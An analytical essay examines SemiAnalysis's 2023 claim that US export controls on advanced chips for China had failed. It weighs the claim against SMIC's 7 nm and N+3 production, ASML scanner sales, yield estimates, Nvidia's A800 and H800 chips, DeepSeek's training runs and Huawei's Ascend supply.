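# SemiAnalysis's 2023 argument that US chip sanctions on China had failed

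## The October 2022 chip rules and what SemiAnalysis said of them

On 12 September 2023 Dylan Patel, Afzal Ahmad and Myron Xie published the article *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023), subtitled "US Sanctions Have Failed". The sanctions were export controls, rules requiring a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. The United States had introduced them in October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. According to the article, eleven months later a Chinese factory was making an advanced phone chip for Huawei, China was still importing billions of dollars of chipmaking equipment, and Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of powerful AI chips from the American designer Nvidia.

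The authors wrote for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries from factory machinery to finished AI models. SemiAnalysis sells a newsletter to subscribers, data models to institutions, and consulting to companies. Patel, its founder and chief analyst, was running it alone in 2020, according to SemiAnalysis's profile *Dylan Patel*. The article reflects that business. It estimates the revenue that Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek stood to lose to Huawei, offers fuller figures to clients, and includes a good deal of information from unnamed contacts in China, some of which the authors classed as hearsay.

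### How a chip is made

Engineers design a chip by laying out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, with specialised software that comes mostly from three companies (Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, a Siemens subsidiary). A factory, or fab, then builds the design layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a film of material. The fab coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto it through a mask. A developing bath washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts into the film where the resist is gone. An advanced chip takes dozens of these rounds, with cleaning and inspection in between. The wafer is then cut into separate dies, and each die is enclosed in a package that connects it to the rest of the device. In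 a leading AI chip, packaging also joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, called a node, in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The number once matched a length on the chip but is now only a label for density. A 7 nm process packs more transistors into a square millimetre than a 14 nm one, and its chips usually run faster for the same power. Outsiders have to identify a node by measuring pitches, the distances from one repeated feature to the next.

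Lithography sets most of the limit on those pitches. The smallest half-pitch that a single exposure can print is roughly

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k, a factor for the quality of the process, cannot go below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the better sort use light of 193 nm. In immersion DUV a film of water between lens and wafer raises the aperture to 1.35, so the floor is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm at an aperture of 0.33, which puts their floor near 10 nm. The finest layers of a 7 nm chip have half-pitches of about 20 nm or less. EUV can print them in one exposure and immersion DUV cannot.

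Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and nobody has ever sold one to China, as Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Wire China. But immersion DUV can also reach 7 nm, through multi-patterning. The fab either splits one fine layer into two or more coarser patterns and prints them in turn, or grows thin spacers on both sides of each printed line and uses the spacers as the pattern, which doubles the number of lines. Each extra step takes time, costs money and adds a chance of misalignment. Dick James, an analyst at TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, pointed out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that Intel and the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC had both made 7 nm products without EUV. He said this meant longer production times and probably lower yields (the share of chips on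 a wafer that work).

### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on 7 October 2022. BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It meant to limit China's ability to buy or make such chips "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Most of the new requirements covered the whole country, not only its army's suppliers, because Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military industry.

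One half of the rule dealt with finished chips. An AI chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded both a limit on computing power and a limit on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The same requirement applied to chips from foreign factories if their makers had relied on certain American technology. Other clauses covered parts for Chinese supercomputers and widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which US exports need a special licence.

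The other half dealt with the means of production, and it worked in two ways. BIS added a short list of machines that nobody could send to China without a licence, whoever the buyer was. That list held eleven kinds of deposition equipment and no lithography machine at all. For everything else under US export rules, the test was the destination. An exporter needed a licence if it knew that the goods were bound for a Chinese fab making any of the following:

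- logic chips (processors) at a node of 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon as fins where older ones lie flat;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, its storage memory, with 128 layers or more.

Exporters needed a licence for chipmaking equipment even if they did not know what the fab made. BIS advised companies to get a statement of use from the customer and to consider anything else they knew. Applications for Chinese-owned fabs of this class faced a presumption of denial, while BIS said it would review applications for American and allied companies' fabs in China case by case. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to service machines in such fabs, even machines that fell outside US export rules.

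In *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), his paper for CSIS, Allen described the package as using four chokepoints: chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components for building those machines. He thought the controls on chipmaking machines marked the break with earlier policy. Washington had long tried to keep China about two nodes behind, but by cutting off spare parts and maintenance, it was now trying to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

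American companies do not make every machine a fab needs, and much of the best equipment comes from Japan and the Netherlands. Both governments introduced their own controls in 2023. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list, effective 23 July. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The Government of the Netherlands announced its order in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September. Neither measure names China, but Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) traces the Japanese one to talks with Washington and The Hague about exports to China.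 Both measures require exporters to get a licence, and the government concerned decides on each sale. The Dutch order had been in force for eleven days when Patel and his co-authors published their verdict on the controls.

### The Huawei phone

Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro on sale in late August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, and disclosed nothing about its processor. The first Trump administration had put Huawei on the Entity List, and in 2020 BIS extended the controls to chips that companies anywhere made for Huawei with American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That cut Huawei off from TSMC, which had made its previous flagship processor, the Kirin 9000. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, noted in *Huawei Strikes Back* that Huawei had dropped from second place among the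 world's phone makers in 2019 to tenth.

A Mate 60 Pro reached TechInsights' laboratory in Ottawa less than a week after it went on sale in China. The engineers removed the packaging from the processor, the Kirin 9000S, and found a die of 107 square millimetres, 2 per cent larger than the Kirin 9000. Several features of the die suggested that it was made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. To identify the process node, TechInsights measured the pitches of the transistor gates, the fins and the lowest layers of metal wiring. They were finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than in the 5 nm chips the firm had examined, so the engineers concluded that the node was 7 nm. The process is called N+2 because its standard cells, the small circuit blocks designers use to build a chip, were shorter and more compact than in N+1,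 SMIC's earlier 7 nm process.

The chip was well past the 16/14 nm threshold in the American rules, and news of it shocked Washington. For Huawei it was also a step back, since TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 at 5 nm. Allen told The Wire China that SMIC could already make 7 nm chips in July 2022 and had all the equipment running in its fabs before the October rules existed. The phone alone therefore doesn't prove that forbidden tools had got through. Allen drew the narrower conclusion that officials had assumed SMIC would have to shut the production line or scale it back sharply without American parts and maintenance, but SMIC had kept it going and improved the process.

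### The argument

Patel and colleagues cover many topics, from phone sales to radar, but their case against the controls consists of three premises and a conclusion.

1. The rules of October 2022 aimed to keep China from making the most advanced chips and from building up AI computing power.
2. Chinese fabs could still buy the tools they needed for 7 nm chips, and in time for 5 nm ones.
3. Chinese companies could still import Nvidia chips almost as good as the banned ones.
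4. Therefore BIS had set the limits too loosely for the rules to achieve their aim.

Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims about trade and engineering, and the argument would depend mostly on them even if Huawei had never released the phone. SemiAnalysis used the phone mainly as a sign of where Chinese chipmaking was heading, and its complaint about tools concerned what SMIC and others kept buying after October 2022.

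The first premise is less secure than it looks because SemiAnalysis describes the aim of the rules inconsistently. Early in the article, it says the official aim is to "limit" Chinese firms' ability to make the highest-end chips, which is close to BIS's own wording. A few paragraphs later, it judges the rules by whether they would keep China from "breaking through the barriers", and by the end it is discussing how to ensure that China does not gain the ability to mass-produce chips for high-end military use in the coming years. A rule can limit something without preventing it. Premises 2 and 3 strongly support the conclusion if the aim was prevention. If the aim was to make Chinese progress slower and more expensive, they show that the rules had gaps, but not how much those gaps mattered.

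SemiAnalysis also made a stronger claim in the title, that the sanctions "have failed", than in the body, where it wrote that the controls "are failing", which leaves room for repair. It listed twenty possible restrictions, without advocating any one of them, and concluded that "the west can still stop China's rise" if it acted decisively. It thought half measures would not work. The article therefore argues against weak controls, and anyone who cites it as evidence that export controls cannot work misreads it. SemiAnalysis also based its forecasts for Chinese chipmaking on the rules staying unchanged.

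Others drew different conclusions from the same phone. Hutcheson worried that sanctions shut technology leaders out of a large market, so they lose money for the research that keeps them ahead. That objection applies to tight controls at least as much as to loose ones. Allen's view was closer to SemiAnalysis's. He told The Wire China that the worst policy was to keep signalling an intent to hold China back while selling it the tools to do without American suppliers, and he thought the October rules had in practice done much of that. But he doubted that stricter American licensing would have been enough by itself, since foreign competitors could fill the orders.

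### Three tests of failure

Whether the controls failed depends on what counts as success, and people on both sides of the dispute have switched between standards, often without saying so. By the simplest standard, the controls succeeded only if China remained unable to make or buy chips beyond the limits. A single good counterexample is enough to show that they failed, and for logic chips the Kirin 9000S is one. Given what SMIC could do in July 2022, the rules were arguably already too late to meet this standard when BIS issued them.

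As with most policies, it is fairer to ask whether the controls slowed China relative to what it would have done without them. This is much harder to answer, because nobody can observe that alternative. An analyst has to estimate what SMIC would have produced with EUV machines and unrestricted servicing, or how many top Nvidia chips Chinese companies would have bought, and compare the estimate with what happened. The controls may have slowed China even if a Chinese fab reports progress, and a chip shortage may have causes other than the controls.

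The remaining test, arguably the official one, is whether China fell further behind the leaders. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. BIS tied the new rules to that remark at a public briefing on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). China can advance every year and still lose ground. Allen described the original limits as a freeze on chip sales at about the state of the art of early 2020. Under such a freeze the gap should widen as the leaders improve their chips, provided that the freeze holds and China cannot make the better chips itself. The result also depends on how the gap is measured. Hutcheson put Chinese logic chips two to two and a half generations behind in 2023. Counted in years, the Kirin 9000S came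 about five years after TSMC's first 7 nm process, and a count of working AI chips could give yet another result. The gap can also grow or shrink because of something TSMC or Nvidia did, independently of the controls.

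## How SMIC made 7 nm chips with tools it could still buy

According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC could expand its 7 nm production without smuggling machines, because it could openly buy nearly everything it needed from the companies that had equipped TSMC and Intel. SMIC's 7 nm line was older than the October rules, so their argument depends on SMIC's ability to add capacity, raise its yield and move on to 5 nm afterwards.

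### Machines that serve two nodes

A 7 nm wafer goes through the same kinds of steps as a 28 nm wafer, but more of them and with less room for error, so a machine precise enough for 7 nm can also do 28 nm work. Patel and colleagues thought most equipment for deposition, etching, cleaning, inspection and ion implantation could do both, and that much of it would also work at 5 nm. Under the October rules' end-use test, a fab outside the Entity List that declared 28 nm production could therefore import most American machines without a licence, as long as the supplier had no reason to doubt the declaration.

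SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so its American suppliers needed licences. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report on five leading toolmakers by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, explains why they often got them. BIS presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below, and decided everything else case by case. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, with the rest pending or returned without action. It approved 39 of a second toolmaker's 66 applications.

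These figures confirm the complaint that licences continued, but they don't show that SMIC could import whatever it needed. The committee did not know which machines the licences covered and thought it very likely that none were advanced. That offers limited reassurance, because a machine that works at both nodes would not count as advanced.

Patel and colleagues also accused SMIC of lying to its suppliers by buying tools for "28 nm" and using them at 7 nm. They asserted that SMIC's older lines were growing much more slowly than the company claimed, but published no count of machines to prove it. A year later, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described two adjacent SMIC fabs, one on the Entity List and the other free to import dual-use tools. An automated overhead track carried wafers between them across a bridge. The restricted fab could therefore send its wafers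 over for a step and take them back, without SMIC having to move a machine. How often SMIC used the bridge this way is unknown.

The 2023 article also said that people inside the equipment companies possibly knew what was happening and were "turning a blind eye", but it named nobody. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported at length what the companies said on their earnings calls that October. ASML's managers said that the vast majority of their DUV machines in China were for mature chips, which go into electric cars, telecoms, industrial equipment and renewable energy. They said China was buying so much because other customers had postponed deliveries and because it was so far from meeting its own demand for chips. Executives at Lam Research, the largest maker of etching machines, said they followed strict guidelines and that diversion was probably much rarer than people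 feared.

The suppliers were probably right about most of their sales. SemiAnalysis accepted that most shipments to China went to mature fabs, and the House committee found that China's share of older chips was rising while its capacity for advanced logic had grown only a little. But an advanced line needs few machines. SemiAnalysis had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 immersion lithography machines, or scanners, at a time when ASML was preparing to ship more than 400 a year. SMIC could therefore equip its 7 nm fab even if nearly all of ASML's customers were making car chips. The committee did not investigate whether any supplier had broken the law, and it accused none of doing so.

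### ASML's NXT:1980i

The allies had tried hardest to restrict lithography, but Patel and colleagues thought they had set the limit in the wrong place. Multi-patterning depends on overlay, which is how accurately a scanner aligns each pattern with the last. The Dutch order of September 2023 covered immersion scanners with an overlay error below 1.5 nm, meaning ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not the older NXT:1980i. Yet TSMC had used the original 1980i to produce more than 100,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm process, at very high yield, and Intel had used the series for its equivalent node. ASML could still sell improved versions of the 1980i to China and service them.

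Washington extended its restrictions to the 1980i five weeks after the article came out, but only for fabs making advanced chips. According to Patel and colleagues, the rule covered only two of SMIC's sites. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two of the newer models, the 2050i and 2100i, fell to zero. China took 26 per cent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in its 2022 financial year, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024.

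The rule worked for the machines it covered, but demand moved to the best one still allowed. The committee added that SMIC's 7 nm production on the 1980i appeared to have much lower efficiency and yield.

### Buying ahead of the rules

The September 2023 article treats China's imports as clear evidence that the controls were not working. SemiAnalysis had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced immersion scanners and had many more on order. Six weeks later, it described the buying more specifically as a rush to get ahead of the next round of controls. China accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's revenue in the third quarter of 2023, and Lam's sales there doubled in three months to $1.67 billion. Patel and colleagues estimated that four large toolmakers together had sales of $8.7 billion in China that quarter, 50 per cent above the previous record. Two of the four had not yet reported, and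 the estimate assumed that they had done about as well as the others.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, explained how the pattern kept repeating. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules because their governments have their own export controls. But those governments often take six months to match a new American rule, and sometimes never do. In the meantime, Chinese companies can order years' worth of equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, paying extra for fast delivery, while American suppliers cannot make those sales.

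The House committee's figures fit this account. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 39 per cent of the companies' worldwide revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. The share was as high as 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron, as Caixin Global reported in *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025). The committee also found that the three American toolmakers' sales to companies under American restrictions at the time of purchase fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Sales to such companies by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled over the same period, to about $4.2 billion. The 2023 article's claim that there were "effectively no bans" is therefore too strong for American sellers, but much closer to the truth for their foreign rivals.

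The totals can mislead. Most of the money went into mature chips. The $38 billion shows how much the controls let through, but it also suggests that Chinese fabs took them seriously, because buyers who rush to stockpile expect the coming rule to hurt them.

### How many wafers

From the number of scanners, Patel and colleagues worked out what SMIC's first 7 nm fab could produce. ASML advertised 330 layers an hour for its latest 1980 model. They halved that, on the assumption that SMIC used older versions and exposed each layer to twice the light. A 7 nm wafer has just over 60 lithography layers, and for simplicity they supposed that 60 of them needed one of these scanners. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so

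15 scanners × 165 layers an hour × 720 hours ÷ 60 layers = 29,700 wafers a month

or about 30,000. The sum leaves no time for maintenance, calibration or waiting for wafers. If the scanners ran 85 per cent of the time, the result would be about 25,000. On the other hand, the authors thought only some 40 of the layers were critical, and SMIC could print some of the rest on older machines. With 40 layers in the sum, the scanners could handle almost 45,000 wafers even without a break. Chinese rumours of 50,000 require 50 layers and about 230 layers an hour, which is possible on paper. As an estimate of what the scanners allowed, 30,000 was reasonable. It is an upper limit for the fab, though, because a shortage of any other kind of machine would hold production below it.

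SMIC does not publish its 7 nm output, and outside estimates disagree. SemiAnalysis put capacity at nearly 20,000 wafers a month in October 2023. In the article, it had expected the fab to have all its scanners by mid-2024 and to reach full production a few quarters later. But Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, put 7 nm capacity at around 20,000 in 2025, as LaPedus reported in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000 for the end of the year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Their figure covers every SMIC line at 7 nm and below, which may explain part of the difference. It is well above the 2023 estimate, while Sankar's is a third below it.

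### How many working chips

SemiAnalysis wrote that even if only half the chips worked, 30,000 wafers a month "could support over 10 million Nvidia H100 GPU ASIC dies a year". The H100 was then Nvidia's best AI chip. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest a scanner can print, and about 63 fit on a standard wafer. A year's 360,000 wafers would therefore hold nearly 23 million dies. Half of that is a little over 11 million, which is consistent with the article's estimate.

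The 50 per cent is harder to defend, because it conflicts with another number in the same article. SemiAnalysis had heard that SMIC's defect density, the average number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre, was about 0.14. If flaws fall at random, the share of dies that escape them all is

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

The simple formula gives a yield of 86 per cent for the phone chip, which measures 1.07 square centimetres. For a die of 8.14 square centimetres, the yield falls to 32 per cent and the annual total to about 7 million. A 50 per cent yield would require a defect density of 0.085 per square centimetre, not far above the level SemiAnalysis attributed to TSMC. The formula slightly underestimates usable yield because Nvidia builds spare blocks into its large chips and can switch off a faulty one, but it also overestimates it by counting chips that work but run too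 slowly or use too much power.

SMIC's 7 million dies would be closer to Nvidia's A100 than to its H100. The A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, is a 7 nm chip with 54 billion transistors. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5 nm-class process and fits 80 billion transistors on a slightly smaller die. SMIC would have to stop making phone chips altogether to produce the 7 million dies, which would still need memory and packaging.

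All of this depends on the yield, and outsiders knew very little about that in 2023. Some commentators, whom the article doesn't name, put it at 10 per cent. Gina Raimondo told Congress that month that she had no evidence China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Patel and colleagues called the 10 per cent figure nonsense and gave three reasons for thinking the yield was good.

SemiAnalysis got its figure for defect density from contacts in China and admitted that hearsay was not enough. It also cited TechInsights' cross-sections of the chip, in which the transistors and lower wiring looked clean and even. This is weak evidence, because TechInsights took its sample from a phone on sale, and Huawei would not have put a failed chip in a phone. Finally, SemiAnalysis cited posts on Chinese forums that showed little difference in performance between phones. A company with a poor yield can relax its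 standards so that more chips pass, but its phones then vary more, as had happened with a Qualcomm chip made by Samsung. The small variation suggests that Huawei had not relaxed its standards. But Huawei might well have kept strict standards and thrown most of its chips away, since it had no other supplier and plenty of state support.

Later estimates fall between those of the two camps. Sankar put the 7 nm yield below 40 per cent when the phone came out and at 60 to 70 per cent in 2025. If defects caused all the losses, a 40 per cent yield on the Kirin 9000S would mean a defect density of about 0.86, six times the figure SemiAnalysis had heard. Sam Wang, a consultant whom LaPedus also quoted, calculated yields from 46 down to 25 per cent for three Huawei chips, a mobile processor and two AI accelerators. Neither Sankar nor Wang had access to SMIC's records. Still, the phone chip's yield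 now looks to have been higher than 10 per cent but short of "good".

SemiAnalysis later became more negative about SMIC's yields. In October 2024 it reported rumours that they were poor, especially for large chips, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues called SMIC's 7 nm yields "poor". They blamed an immature process, the export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. Die size explains some of the change, since a defect density of 0.14 is fine for a phone chip but bad for a big AI chip. Immaturity is harder to reconcile with the 2023 article, which already described the process as "healthy". A chipmaker can keep producing at a poor yield if someone pays for the waste, and Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC's advanced fabs would not be viable without subsidies.

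### The forecast of a 5 nm chip

Patel and colleagues made one prediction precise enough to check, that Huawei and SMIC would have "a true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026" if the restrictions stayed as they were. They expected SMIC to call the process N+3 and defined 5 nm as more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre.

They also estimated that the extra patterning needed without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 per cent. Lithography makes up about 30 per cent of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer, so the whole wafer would cost 17 or 18 per cent more, which they rounded to 20. They acknowledged that lower yields would push the figure up. If a wafer cost 18 per cent more and half as many of its chips worked, each working chip would cost about 2.4 times as much.

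In mid-2025 TechInsights examined the processor in a new Huawei laptop and found that SMIC had made it with the old N+2 process. Reports from China had said it was a 5 nm chip, which would have fulfilled the forecast. Sankar believed that SMIC had something like a 5.5 nm process on a pilot line, with yields below 20 per cent. Later that year Huawei began selling its Mate 80 phones, whose Kirin 9030 processor was made with N+3. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

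SemiAnalysis measured the same process, N+3, in its own teardown laboratory in June 2026. The laboratory imaged thin slices of the chip with an electron microscope, and Ahmad and Wagner (2026) reported the results in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* They calculated density using a standard mix of two common circuits, 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. N+3 had 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. Afzal Ahmad co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 article whose forecast the measurement contradicts.

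SMIC delivered N+3 on time but about 13 per cent below the promised density. Without EUV, it had to make the finest wiring, at a pitch of 32.5 nm, by growing spacers twice to turn each printed line into four, whereas TSMC's N6 appears to need only one doubling. The Kirin 9030 was still inefficient despite the density of the process. Its fastest core used about 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core did 20 per cent more work on about 1 watt, though some of that gap is due to Huawei's designs. Ahmad and Wagner outlined a possible N+4 at 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's 5 nm, and expected it to be harder to reach than N+3 had been.

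The US tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, but shipments to China of the 1980i, the machine the prediction depended on, kept growing.

Huawei's next phone chip is denser because it stacks two dies, not because its transistors are smaller, so it does not support the prediction. The Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026, has 238 million transistors per square millimetre by Huawei's count, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's chip business, wrote that shrinking transistors beyond 7 nm requires EUV, which the company cannot get. So its engineers split each major circuit across two dies and bonded them face to face with some 50 million tiny copper connections. This shortens the distance signals travel, and by Huawei's measurements the main processor blocks do the same work on 41 to 66 per cent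 less power.

The transistors have not shrunk. A teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which Bùi described in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, identified one die as N+3 and the other as the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Huawei also calculates density differently from SemiAnalysis. By Huawei's method, even the unstacked Kirin 9030 Pro exceeds 130 million transistors per square millimetre, while SemiAnalysis measured the same process at 113.4 million. If the 238 million is spread over both dies, each square millimetre of silicon holds 119 million.

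By SemiAnalysis's 2023 definition, then, this is not a 5 nm chip. It better fits another remark in the same article, that advanced packaging would help keep China competitive even if its fabs remained at 7 nm. Huawei has used chip stacking sparingly so far. Of the three main phones in the Mate 90 series, launched on 1 October, only the most expensive has the stacked chip, and the cheapest still runs on the Kirin 9030, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026).

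## AI chips China could import and AI chips it could make

The case against the controls rested on imported chips as well as SMIC's progress. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese AI would be "extremely strong" even without domestic chips, because Nvidia had quickly replaced the banned A100 and H100 with versions for China, the A800 and H800, which they called "effectively just as capable".

### The two limits

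The October 2022 rules caught an AI chip only if it reached both of their limits. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit on links to other chips as a total transfer rate, in both directions, of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, not counting traffic to memory. The limit on computing power was a score of 4,800, calculated as

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

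The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at 600 GB/s, so it reached both limits and needed a licence. For the A800, Nvidia kept the computing power and cut the link speed to 400 GB/s. The A800 still scored more than 4,800, but its links were now below the speed limit, so Nvidia could export it to China without a licence.

| Chip | Score | Links (GB/s) | Licence needed? |
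|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |
| SemiAnalysis's hypothetical chip | about 158,000 | 500 | No |

The last row is a chip that Patel and colleagues made up to illustrate the problem. It would have ten times the computing power of an H100, five times the memory bandwidth and 500 GB/s of networking. Its score would be 33 times the limit, but Chinese companies could still have imported it, because the rule allowed any amount of computing power in a chip whose links were slow enough. BIS presumably added the condition on links to avoid restricting powerful chips that people use singly, such as graphics cards for games.

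### What the slower links cost

Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so engineers divide the work. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each calculation within a layer of the model and constantly exchange results. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass results along. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip works on its own portion of the training data and fetches pieces of the model from the others as needed. Patel and colleagues thought 400 GB/s was enough for all three methods. They added that the fast links only join chips inside one server. In clusters of tens of thousands of H100s, each chip sent data beyond its server at just 50 GB/s, a twelfth of the limit.

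The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested this when it trained DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by its engineers, reports that the reduced bandwidth was a challenge and that they avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient on such slow links. The article was therefore wrong about tensor parallelism, one of its three methods.

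DeepSeek trained its V3 model despite slower links between the chips within each server, though this took a good deal of engineering. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company divided the model into 16 pipeline stages. Much of the model consists of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few work on any given piece of text, and the engineers spread these over eight servers. They also wrote their own communication software and scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit. Each server had eight network cards running at 50 GB/s, the same speed per chip as in the big H100 clusters.

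Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. AI training hardly uses these, but physical simulations do, including simulations for the kind of weapons research that BIS had given as a reason for the rules.

### The forecasts for 2024

Patel and colleagues said it was "not even a question" that several Chinese firms would be able to train a better model than GPT-4 in 2024. DeepSeek's V3, released in the last week of that year, beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 arguably did too. The prediction held, but GPT-4 dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had released newer models since. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues judged the newest American models to be considerably ahead of DeepSeek's R1, especially at tasks that require a model to act on its own.

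They had also predicted that China would have more than a million Nvidia chips of at least A100 quality by the end of 2024. This is harder to check, because the total depends on how many chips smugglers brought in and on whether it includes the H20, a chip Nvidia later designed for China with more memory than an H100 but far less computing power. In October 2023 Patel and colleagues put shipments of the A800 and H800 at "hundreds of thousands". Washington had just blocked both models, but the ban would be a poor excuse if the prediction was wrong, since SemiAnalysis said its estimates of Nvidia's production had for months assumed a ban in that quarter. A count of chips in China also leaves out those that Chinese companies could use abroad. ByteDance, for example, trained its Seed models on an American cloud service, according to Patel and colleagues.

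### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek-V3 is a nearly ideal example for those who think the rules let too much through. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which had more than three times the permitted score but which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. On paper, those chips have the computing power of about 6,500 A100s. That is roughly a quarter of the 24,000 A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4, by Patel and colleagues' count, though the comparison ignores how long each company ran its chips. Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of H800s, so if 2,048 were enough to train V3, the rules had let through far more computing power than DeepSeek needed.

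The other reading is that DeepSeek was short of computing power and said so. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen (2025) quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results. Allen attributed this to training on H800s instead of H100s. That seems too large a difference to result from the H800's slower links between chips, given how well DeepSeek had worked around them.

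The shortage continued after V3. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek kept R1 slow for its users in order to save computing power, and that its use of Huawei chips had delayed its next model. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

These readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different rules. Nvidia could sell the H800 under the 2022 test, which Washington had dropped nine months before Liang spoke. V3 therefore supports SemiAnalysis's argument about the original limits, while the later shortage suggests that the tighter limits had more effect. A single successful training run is also weak evidence of how many experiments a company had to give up or how many users it could serve.

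### Huawei's chips and TSMC's dies

The 2023 article also predicted that Huawei, Biren, Alibaba, Baidu and others would "easily" deliver significant volumes of A100-class chips from SMIC's 7 nm lines within two years. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C, which joins two large dies in one package. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C has about four-fifths of the computing power of an H100, or two and a half times that of an A100.

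SMIC's part in this was much smaller than forecast. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch calls a shell company. A 910C takes two dies and the older 910B takes one, so the two years' shipments needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. In principle, TSMC's dies could have covered all of them, with some to spare for packaging losses. SMIC did supply some dies, but Patel and colleagues wrote that there would have been far fewer Ascend chips without those from TSMC.

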